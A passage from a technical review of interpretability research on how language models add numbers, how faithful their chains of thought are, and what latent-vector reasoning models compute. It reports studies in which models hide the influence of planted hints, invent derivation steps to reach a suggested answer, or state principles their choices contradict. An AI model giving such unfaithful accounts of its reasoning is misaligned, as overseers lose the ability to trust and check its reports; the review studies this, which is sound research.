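| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The closest competing answers are off by 10, so a noisy version of this method should make errors of 10 more often than errors of 1.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. Inserting the real original activation raised the original answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result was not just due to the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication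 by 1.5, the helix raised the score by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation, and did worse than a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations. The model may also represent numbers in other ways that matter more for multiplication.

They also found that the activation at the last position resembles the helix for the sum. But a network stores cosines and sines, and these cannot simply be added. The relevant identity is

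cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 6 and 9 on the ten-step circle, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which is −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use identities like this, but could not isolate the calculation. Their evidence is stronger for the input and output angles than for the step between them.

### One process or several

The helix and the bag of heuristics can both describe the same neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats them as opposing accounts, because models have an algorithm under the first and no robust algorithm under the second. But the wave cos(36° × (s − 5)) equals 1 when the sum s ends in 5, and is at most 0.81 otherwise, so a neuron that is active only when this wave exceeds 0.9 implements the heuristic "the sum ends in 5". The middle step in the helix account could consist of many such neurons.

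Some heuristics are harder to describe as waves. A neuron that activates only for results between 150 and 180 needs more than the hundred-step circle, which would also activate it between 50 and 80. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and these don't fit a set of waves either. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, they recovered about 75 percent of the performance obtained with the real inputs. The unrecovered performance would be a good place to look for heuristics that are not periodic.

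*Arithmetic in the Wild* connects the two accounts in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, which form separate groups for circles of different periods. Each neuron's output points towards the circle that matches its pattern of activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most of the addition features in transcoders trained on the same layer closely resembled individual neurons. Removing the addition neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent, and removing the 87 transcoder features lowered it to 30.6 percent. At least in this layer, neurons, features and circles seem to describe largely the same process.

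A geometric explanation can still be wrong if it relies on the wrong representation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles for ordinary numbers, and only later converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle of 12, but it does not find the answer by moving six places round that circle. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases. This includes cases in which it answered 114 instead of 14, as expected if the transferred information specified the last two digits but not the hundreds.

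They also changed the positions on several circles at once to match a chosen sum, and the answers shifted towards it, even for months, weekdays and hours. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses the circles. But they had to strengthen the signal tenfold, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully determine the answer.

Other work supports parts of these accounts using different methods and tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that match the types of features in Claude's addition graph. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that Llama 3 models use a shared circuit for symbolic sums, code and word problems. But the addition results in all four studies come from Llama 3 models, which date from 2024, so they do not show whether newer models add the same way.

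Part of the dispute is about what counts as an "algorithm", and it can persist even when both sides agree on what the neurons do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama's circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, but cautions that a single label suggests one self-contained mechanism when there are several that interact. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for something more robust, and point to the sums their models get wrong.

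### Counting characters

Another study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes one process both as separate features and as movement along a curve. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. A family of features represents this count, with each feature responding to a different range. The activation also moves along a curve in a few dimensions as the count grows. Attention heads twist such curves to estimate how much room is left on the line.

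The features are like markers along the curve. If one marker were at 30 characters and the next at 40, a count of 33 would activate the first strongly and the second weakly. A list of active features makes it look as if the model switches between categories, while the curve shows that the count changes gradually and neighbouring features overlap. The curve also makes it easier to describe the comparison between the count and the line width, which would otherwise require listing many pairs of features.

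### What the accounts of addition leave out

| Account | What it makes clear | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's written steps | An order that a person could follow | The parallel paths and the approximate estimate |
| Bag of heuristics | Which patterns activate each neuron | How neurons build on one another, and in what order |
| Helix | Why a few circles are enough for many sums | Patterns that are not periodic, and how the model combines the two numbers |
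| Feature graph | Which features influenced which on one prompt | Why attention moved the numbers, and whatever is in the error terms |

Some of these omissions come from Claude's account, not from the verbal format. Claude could have mentioned the two parallel paths in one sentence. Exact quantities are harder to put into words. "Near 92" doesn't specify how strongly the model favours 92 over 97, and a full description would need a number for every possible sum.

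The published interventions also leave some doubt about whether Claude carries a 1. Suppressing the final 6 of 36 gave 98, but column addition would give the same answer if a 9 replaced the 6, because 39 + 59 is 98. The simplest version of the two-path account wrongly predicts 88, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 8. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the 9 at the start of 98 to other signals about the sum's size.

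A better test would replace the features for the final 9 in 59 with those for a final 0 and leave the features for approximate size unchanged. If the model used column addition, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 86. If the two-path account is right, the sum should still be near 92 but end in 6, so the model should answer 96.

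## Written reasoning as explanation and as part of the computation

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. Unlike an extracted rule or a feature graph, it is part of the process it seems to describe. The model takes each token it writes as input for the next, so the tokens are intermediate states of its computation. They also form sentences that look like a report of the model's reasoning, and many researchers rely on that report. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that in 21.7 percent of the papers, the main claims depend on the text being a faithful account of the model's internal computation.

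### Influence, truth and prediction

The claim that a chain of thought explains an answer can mean that the text influenced the answer, that it accurately describes how the model produced the answer, or that it helps a reader predict what the model will do with other inputs. A text can have one of these properties without having all three.

Barez and colleagues discuss a case that Lindsey and colleagues traced with an attribution graph. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and the final result as 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards. It needed a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5, so it wrote 0.8. If the model then multiplied the written 0.8 by 5, the text influenced the answer, since a different number would have led to a different result. But the text still gives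 a false account of where the 0.8 came from.

A model could work out an answer before writing anything and then write down exactly the steps it took. The text would be true even though it had not influenced the answer.

Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include all critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition seems out of place, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful chain of thought would show that bad reasoning.

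### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. They know the hint affected the answer, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints such as "the answer is C" to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39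 percent.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the pattern with three smaller models and then questioned what it means. Their hints were a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the texts did not mention it, in every combination of model, dataset and hint. But the test does not distinguish an incomplete text from an invented one.

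To distinguish incomplete texts from unfaithful ones, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion and the model Gemma-3-4B, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 texts. They take the increase as a sign that many of the texts were incomplete, not unfaithful. However, the chance rises with k whenever a single text has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each text had a 13 percent chance, 16 texts would be enough to reach about 90 percent, and a user normally sees only one. For the metadata and the black squares, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

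The test can also err in the other direction, because a text may mention a hint that played no part in the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge such cases, and it agreed with their labels 80 percent of the time. The test also requires models that are misled by hints, and newer models are misled less often.

Causal mediation analysis separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. For example, one can take the text a model wrote after seeing the hint and attach it to the question without the hint. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the text carried the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that texts which never mention a hint can carry part of its effect. They present this as a point in favour of chains of thought, and it does show that the texts affected the answers. But the derivation with the invented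 cosine could carry a hint's effect in the same way.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Other tests change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off the text after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what was left. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

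The text clearly influenced the model's answer to one question, about a population in which 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. After the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent, it calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

The model had 175 billion parameters. Its results varied widely across the eight tasks, four of which appear in the table. The middle columns give the chance that the answer changes, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

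| Task | Answer changes after a cut | Answer changes after a mistake | Accuracy without and with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% and 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% and 43% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% and 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% and 96% |

On the logic questions, the text often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so influence and usefulness are separate too.

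Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the test, which takes the log-probability of the answer given the whole text and subtracts its log-probability given only the steps before step i. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 given the full text and 0.45 given only the first two steps, the score for step 3 is log 0.9 − log 0.45, or about 0.69. This score measures the combined effect of step 3 and everything after it. Inserting mistakes can make the text unnatural, and cutting steps avoids this problem.

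These tests measure how much the written reasoning influences the answer, not whether it is a true account of how the model reached that answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning that influences the answer can be unfaithful. They also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but this may only mean that larger models can answer more questions without the written reasoning.

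Two more tests checked for hidden uses of the text. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no text, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Paraphrasing it made little difference, so the model was probably not relying on a code in the exact wording. However, the result with dots does not rule out that the model does unwritten work while it processes real words.

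### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's weights instead of its text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in detail:

1. Split the chain of thought into steps.
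2. Train the model to make the content words of one step less probable, with a penalty for changing its predictions on steps from other texts.
3. Ask the question again, without a chain of thought.
4. If the answer has changed, count the step as faithful.

The training in step 2 minimises the quantity

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the step before and after the change, and β is a positive constant. The ratio starts at 1, and the quantity shrinks towards zero as the model comes to find the step less probable.

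Tutek and colleagues applied the method to four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Making a model unlearn a single reasoning step frequently changed its answer, but the steps that had this effect were often not the ones people found plausible.

If unlearning a step changes the model's answer, that is evidence that the model's weights contain information related to the step and that the answer depends on it. This comes closer to testing whether the text is true than cutting the text does, but it does not show that the model used the information in the way the text describes. Unlearning may also damage related knowledge. A whole text passes if any one of its steps does, which favours long texts. If unlearning each step had a 5 percent chance of changing the answer through damage alone, a ten-step text would pass by accident about 40 percent of the time.

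Zaman and Srivastava tested written reasoning that did not mention a hint, both by removing the text and by unlearning its steps. Replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares hint. On every task and with every hint, at least half of the Llama texts that the unlearning test could assess passed it. Gemma-3-4B did better on the removal test and worse on the unlearning test.

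A text can therefore fail the hint test and pass the other two. Such a text left out a cause of the answer but still influenced it, and the answer also depended on related information in the weights. None of these results shows whether the written steps describe what the model did.

### Comparing an explanation with activations

A more direct approach is to look for the stated reasons inside the model. Two studies did this for explanations that models wrote after answering. These explanations cannot have influenced the answers, so the only question is whether they are true.

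*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) used two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The obvious way to reach "Sweden" is to identify Ingmar Bergman first. A second language model picked out the person named in the first model's explanation. The researchers then used a method that puts activations into words, and counted the explanation as faithful if the same name came up in a set of activations where earlier work had found such intermediate results.

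Gemma-2-27B answered only 22.3 percent of the questions correctly. For those questions, 77.8 percent of its explanations named the right intermediate link, but the method found that link in the activations in only 64.9 percent of cases. So in at least 12.9 percent of cases, the explanation named the right link but the method did not find it in the activations. The method may have missed it, or the model may have gone straight from the film to the country and then explained its answer with a fact it knew but had not used.

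Finding the name, like a successful probe, does not show that the model used it. Bhan and colleagues therefore added an intervention in their tests on classifying news articles and legal texts. They gradually subtracted the direction for a concept from the activations and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. They counted a concept as important only if the change was statistically significant. The faithfulness score is the share of the explanation's concepts that are important. For Gemma-2-9B's correct answers, it was 96 percent on news articles and 56 percent on legal texts.

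This is a good test of whether each stated concept matters. However, the score does not measure how the explanation connects those concepts, and it does not fall if the explanation omits the most important one.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared the parts of a model that affect its answer with the parts that affect its explanation. Their technique, activation patching, needs three kinds of run. The clean run uses the original question. The corrupted run replaces a few words so that a different answer becomes correct. The patched run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single activation from the clean run, and its effect is

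effect = probability in the patched run − probability in the corrupted run

Repeating this for many positions and layers gives one table of effects for the answer and another for the words of the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 if the effects have the same pattern, even if they are larger in one table than in the other.

Across six Gemma-2 models and three tasks, instruction-tuned models mostly scored higher than their base versions. For the 2-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.25. Explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to score higher, though Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the samples were small.

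An explanation can score well here even if it is false, because the score compares where the influence comes from, not what the words mean. When asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, two versions of the 27-billion-parameter model both chose "loving couple". The tuned version explained that such a couple provides a supportive environment, and scored 0.56. The other wrote that birth, sex and adoption "are related to the parents" but that "loving couple" describes parents best, and scored 0.70. The odder explanation may be closer to how that model chose, but the score is not enough to show this, since an explanation that used the same words of the question to reach the opposite conclusion might score just as high.

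### Predicting a model from its explanations

The strongest recent evidence that models' explanations are faithful comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). A faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, so they tested this in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics.

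For each pair, the model gave a yes-or-no judgement on one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Sometimes the explanation came before the judgement and sometimes after. The other case in the pair differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five predictor models had to guess the judgement on this other case, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is

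gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 30 percent of the errors (0.06 / 0.20), so the gain is 30 percent.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The results were similar when the predictors saw the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. This is much better evidence than earlier tests gave that explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour. The test still works on models that ignore hints. Mayne and colleagues note that developers have few ways to check faithfulness, and quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company reports having no viable dedicated evaluations of faithfulness.

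However, an explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model works, as the wrong pairing did for the four-input circuit. Suppose a model bases its judgement on chest pain during exercise, but its explanation cites the patient's age. If age and chest pain go together in the real data from which the cases are drawn, a predictor that relies on the false explanation will often be right.

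Mayne and colleagues addressed part of this concern by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no information about how the original model had reached its answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
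| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information an outsider lacks. But an outsider's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Any capable model that sees the case and the answer can therefore supply most of what helps the predictors, so that part of the gain is not evidence that a model can report its own process. Even the remaining advantage could come from a model's knowledge of its general tendencies rather than of what happened in that case.

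The test is more convincing when an explanation fails it. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle doesn't mention gender and would have led to the same choice both times. Each model answered each case only once, so one reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

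### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought contains very little of what a model computes while writing it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. To choose that token, a model the size of Gaperon computes about 131,000 numbers in the residual stream at the last position alone. Later steps can use results among these numbers through attention, even if the model never puts them into words. Claude's two parallel paths for addition fit inside a single forward pass.

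Sometimes the text shows a gap between the written reasoning and the model's computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

A model may also be able to answer long before its chain of thought ends. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought at regular intervals in 11 languages, asked for the answer each time, and recorded whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The table gives accuracy averaged over all cut-off points and, in brackets, the part that came from texts in which the answer had not yet appeared.

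| Model and language | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, English | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| R1-Qwen-32B, Swahili | 0.38 (0.30) | 0.01 (0.00) |
| Nemotron-32B, English | 0.88 (0.11) | 0.43 (0.02) |

On school problems in English, R1-Qwen-32B could often give the answer before its written reasoning contained it. Nemotron instead often stated the answer in the first fifth of its text and then kept writing. On competition problems, hardly any correct answers came before they appeared in the text.

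Memory explains some of the early answers. Liu and colleagues took the school problems that R1-Qwen-32B could solve in English without a chain of thought and changed one number in each. Again without a chain of thought, the model gave the old answer to 32 percent of the changed problems, although about a tenth of the changes did not affect the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that the text mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. Without any of the text, the model solved only about 20 percent of the school problems on a single attempt in languages such as English, and its accuracy rose as it saw more of its text. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are left if six boxes hold 12 each and 15 pens go missing. Once the text contains "6 × 12 = 72", the model only has to subtract 15. It can answer 57 before writing 57, but it may have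 relied heavily on the written 72.

The text records only one of the routes a model might have taken. If a model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "13" a probability of 0.4 and then writes "12", the text doesn't show how close the choice was. This can matter a lot. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 texts for each question, with the same professor's opinion in the prompt each time, some texts mentioned the opinion and others did not. Yeo and colleagues found that the answer options together had a much larger effect than the chosen option alone, and suggest that the model may weigh the alternatives. This is weak evidence, because five options will usually have more effect than one. But writing a token does force a choice that a vector can leave open, which is one reason researchers are interested in models that reason without words.

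## Reasoning in continuous vectors and in images

Latent reasoning models pass vectors instead of words between reasoning steps. Two of the most studied are Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) and CODI (Shen et al., 2025). Their reasoning steps contain no text, so describing them in words requires decoding the vectors. Other models reason partly by cropping, drawing on or generating images. People can look at these images, but seeing them does not show that the model used them.

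### A vector in place of a word

An ordinary language model uses the final layer's vector at the last position, h, only to choose the next token, and then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut skips the choice of token and uses h itself as the next input. CODI first passes h through a small trained network, g, and uses the output.

ordinary model: next input = embedding of the token chosen from h

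Coconut: next input = h

CODI: next input = g(h)

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies versions of Coconut and CODI in which a marker starts the latent reasoning, six latent steps follow, and a second marker returns the model to ordinary text for the answer. Both models learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages. CODI's training runs a written and a latent version side by side and moves one key activation of the latent version closer to its written counterpart.

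Suppose a question is about routes through a graph, and three branches, A, B and C, lead away from the start. Let the orthogonal unit vectors a, b and c represent the branches, and let h = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c. A model that writes "Go to A" drops B and C from its next input, along with all three weights. If A is a dead end, the model has to detect this and write another step. A latent model keeps all three branches and their weights. If its layers replace a, b and c with vectors d, e and f for the nodes that come next, the next vector is 0.5d + 0.3e + 0.2f, and the model has moved along three routes in one step. Hao and colleagues believed that Coconut searches graphs in roughly this way.

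A longer sentence could list all three branches with their weights, but whoever wrote it would still have to interpret the weights. A weight of 0.3 on B could mean that B is probably wrong or that the model has given B less attention so far, and nothing in the vector distinguishes the two.

Researchers usually read such vectors with vocabulary projection, which applies the unembedding to h as if the model were about to write a word. If a, b and c are also the unembedding vectors for the words "A", "B" and "C", the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A softmax over these three words alone gives probabilities of 39, 32 and 29 percent. Making the vector ten times as long changes the probabilities to 84, 11 and 4 percent but keeps the order the same, so the order is more informative than the probabilities. Vocabulary projection also misses anything in h that later steps use but that does not align with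 a word's unembedding vector.

### Whether the answer needs the latent steps

Decoding a latent step explains little if the model would give the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five steps, and compared the answers with those after all six. They used two sets of logic questions, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, which ask whether something belongs to a category, given a list of statements like "every cat is a mammal". On these questions, the latent models rarely needed any latent steps, whereas models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98 percent of their text.

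This is surprising because Coconut, built on GPT-2 small, answered 98.0 percent of ProsQA questions correctly, compared with 76.0 percent for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly. But Coconut's training also included written solutions, while the other model's did not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer directly, after written steps, or after latent steps. On both sets of logic questions, the Coconut version did equally well with and without latent steps, and the CODI version's results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Coconut's advantage seems to come from its training rather than from what the latent steps compute.

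Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the latent steps from models based on GPT-2 small and added two controls. One control has Coconut's format and training schedule but fills the latent positions with learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. The other is Coconut with its training stages partly mixed up. The table gives accuracy with and without the latent positions.

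| Model | Graph questions (ProsQA) | School arithmetic (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% and 97.8% | 35.7% and 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0% and 91.8% | 30.8% and 39.1% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% and 95.6% | 26.4% and 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% and 80.0% | 41.8% and 25.6% |

On arithmetic, most of the models clearly rely on the latent positions, but Coconut's drop to 7.7 percent without its latent steps probably overstates how much those steps compute. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, a GPT-2 trained to answer school arithmetic directly reached 16.8 percent. Coconut presumably fell below that because it was trained with latent steps. The mixed-up version improved without its latent steps, becoming more accurate than the standard Coconut with all six.

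### Reading arithmetic out of the vectors

Because the latent steps mattered on arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked there for the expected reasoning. One problem says that Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and asks how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Vocabulary projection of Coconut's vectors gave these candidates, among others:

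| Vector | Relevant numbers among the top ten candidates |
|---|---|
| First | 3, 10 and 30 |
| Second | 30, in first place |
| Fourth | 5 and 8 |
| Fifth | 40, in first place |
| Seventh | 70, in first place |

The lists also contained unrelated candidates, such as "whereas" and 44. To check whole solutions automatically, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched backwards from the answer for each step's operands, which had to appear before its result. They left out plus and times signs because these models rarely encode them in a form that vocabulary projection can read.

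For correct answers, the search found at least one expected solution in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model, when operands could come from the question itself. Without that allowance, the rate was 65 percent for Coconut on GPT-2 and only 8 to 17 percent for the other three models. The allowance is reasonable because a model can reread the question through attention and doesn't need to copy the operands into its vectors. But the lower rates mean that for three of the four models, the vectors mostly contain intermediate results rather than whole steps.

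As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so the candidate lists are not long enough to contain just any solution. A wrong calculation using numbers from the same question would be a harder control, because its operands would always be available.

The backward search needs a known solution. For cases without one, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a way to propose steps and verify them:

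1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a vector's projection as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question, earlier results and candidates from the previous position.
3. Change one operand in the question and check whether the projected result changes as the calculation predicts. Do this three times for each proposed step.
4. Link the verified steps, working backwards from the answer.

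In Carmen's problem, the 40 could come from 5 × 8 or from adding the earlier result 30 to the 10 in the question. If we change the sudoku time from 5 to 6 minutes, the first calculation gives 48 and the second still gives 40. The procedure can therefore identify the operation even though the vector's candidates include no times sign.

For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a verified solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67 percent when each step had to pass all three. Incorrect answers had verified solutions much less often, by up to 62 percentage points. Coconut's rate of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower on the larger Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2.

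These checks show that a vector's content changes with the question as a particular calculation predicts, but they don't show that the model uses that content. One could test this by keeping the question the same, replacing the vector that decodes to 40 with one that decodes to 48, and seeing whether the answer changes from 70 to 78.

### The same patterns in control models

Aswal and colleagues looked for the patterns that earlier researchers had interpreted as graph search and as a scratchpad for arithmetic. On graph questions, they measured how much probability Coconut gave to the nodes at each depth. Over the latent steps, probability gathered on the nodes that lead to the target, as Hao and colleagues had reported. But the control with learned tokens showed the same pattern without feeding any vector back. Mixing up the training stages reversed the pattern, even though that model did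 feed its vectors back. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback thought to carry out the search.

The arithmetic results were similar. The control without feedback produced expected intermediate results more often than CODI did. The first latent step sometimes matched the first written step, but the match was much weaker at later steps in every model.

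In both studies, latent steps were unnecessary on these graph questions but mattered on arithmetic, and the researchers could decode intermediate results. They disagree about what the decoded results mean. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take them as evidence that the models solve arithmetic problems step by step, in compressed form. Aswal and colleagues argue that, without matched controls and interventions, readable patterns cannot establish how a model reasons.

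The controls show that a readable pattern does not establish that feedback produced it, but they do not refute the step-by-step account. A transformer can calculate 5 × 8 at an extra position whether or not that position receives the previous vector, so the control without feedback may also be solving the problem in steps. Part of the disagreement also comes from how strictly the studies match steps. Aswal and colleagues compared each latent step with the written step of the same number, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe only required operands to come before results.

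Better evidence that the vectors carry useful content comes from activation patching. During a run on a question with a different answer, Aswal and colleagues restored the original question's activations at chosen positions. Their measure is

recovery = 1 − (difference from the original predictions after restoring / difference before restoring)

Restoring the latent positions recovered nothing on graph questions, but on arithmetic, restoring all of them together worked better than restoring any other set of positions for Coconut and CODI. In arithmetic, the latent positions therefore hold information that can determine the answer even when the rest of the run concerns another problem. The intervention does not show whether that information is the decoded 40 or something else.

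Aswal and colleagues also argue that latent steps are not simply used or unused. On graph questions, removing the directions to which the answer was most sensitive changed nothing, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. However, some of these changes required very strong amplification, in a range that went up to 100 times normal strength. The changes show what the model can respond to, which may have little to do with how it computes answers in an ordinary run.

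Both studies used very small models. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion. The researchers trained almost every model for a single task with six latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the models' vectors may be unusually easy to put into words because the models learned from written solutions.

### Larger latent models

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied Coconut and CODI on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Setting one latent vector at a time to zero changed 10 to 20 percent or more of arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly fewer than 10 percent of commonsense answers. Answers from the stronger models changed less often.

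They also measured how far the effect of changing one step spread to later steps. In written reasoning, a step mainly affected the next one. In latent reasoning, the effect often skipped neighbouring steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. A list of decoded steps in order could therefore report every result correctly and still misdescribe which results led to which.

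For yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied from run to run, Li and colleagues tested whether both answers stayed plausible during the latent steps. Their score is the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.4. When they scored each answer within a fixed template, one dominated from early on, but when they read the vectors with a separate prompt, both kept considerable support until the last step. In the graph example, two such methods could give different results on whether the vector still contains branches B and C.

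*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from models with up to 8 billion parameters. It calls latent vectors faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps because a simple linear map can turn them into vectors close to those at the ends of written steps. Yet removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Transplanting latent vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5 percent of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0 percent. The written reasoning may have had such a large effect because it contained the other problem's result, which the model could copy. Even so, a vector can closely resemble a reasoning step without influencing the answer much.

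### What a drawing has to settle

Translating between words and images poses a different problem from decoding vectors. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) contrasts text, which is made of separate symbols, with pixels, which form a continuous whole. A model that alternates between the two has to translate between them twice in every cycle.

The sentence "The cup is left of the plate" doesn't specify the distance or angle between the two objects, but anyone who draws the scene has to choose both. If the plate is at (10, 5), the cup could be at (4, 5), which is 6 units away and level with the plate, or at (7, 9), which is 5 units away, up and to the left at about 53 degrees above the horizontal.

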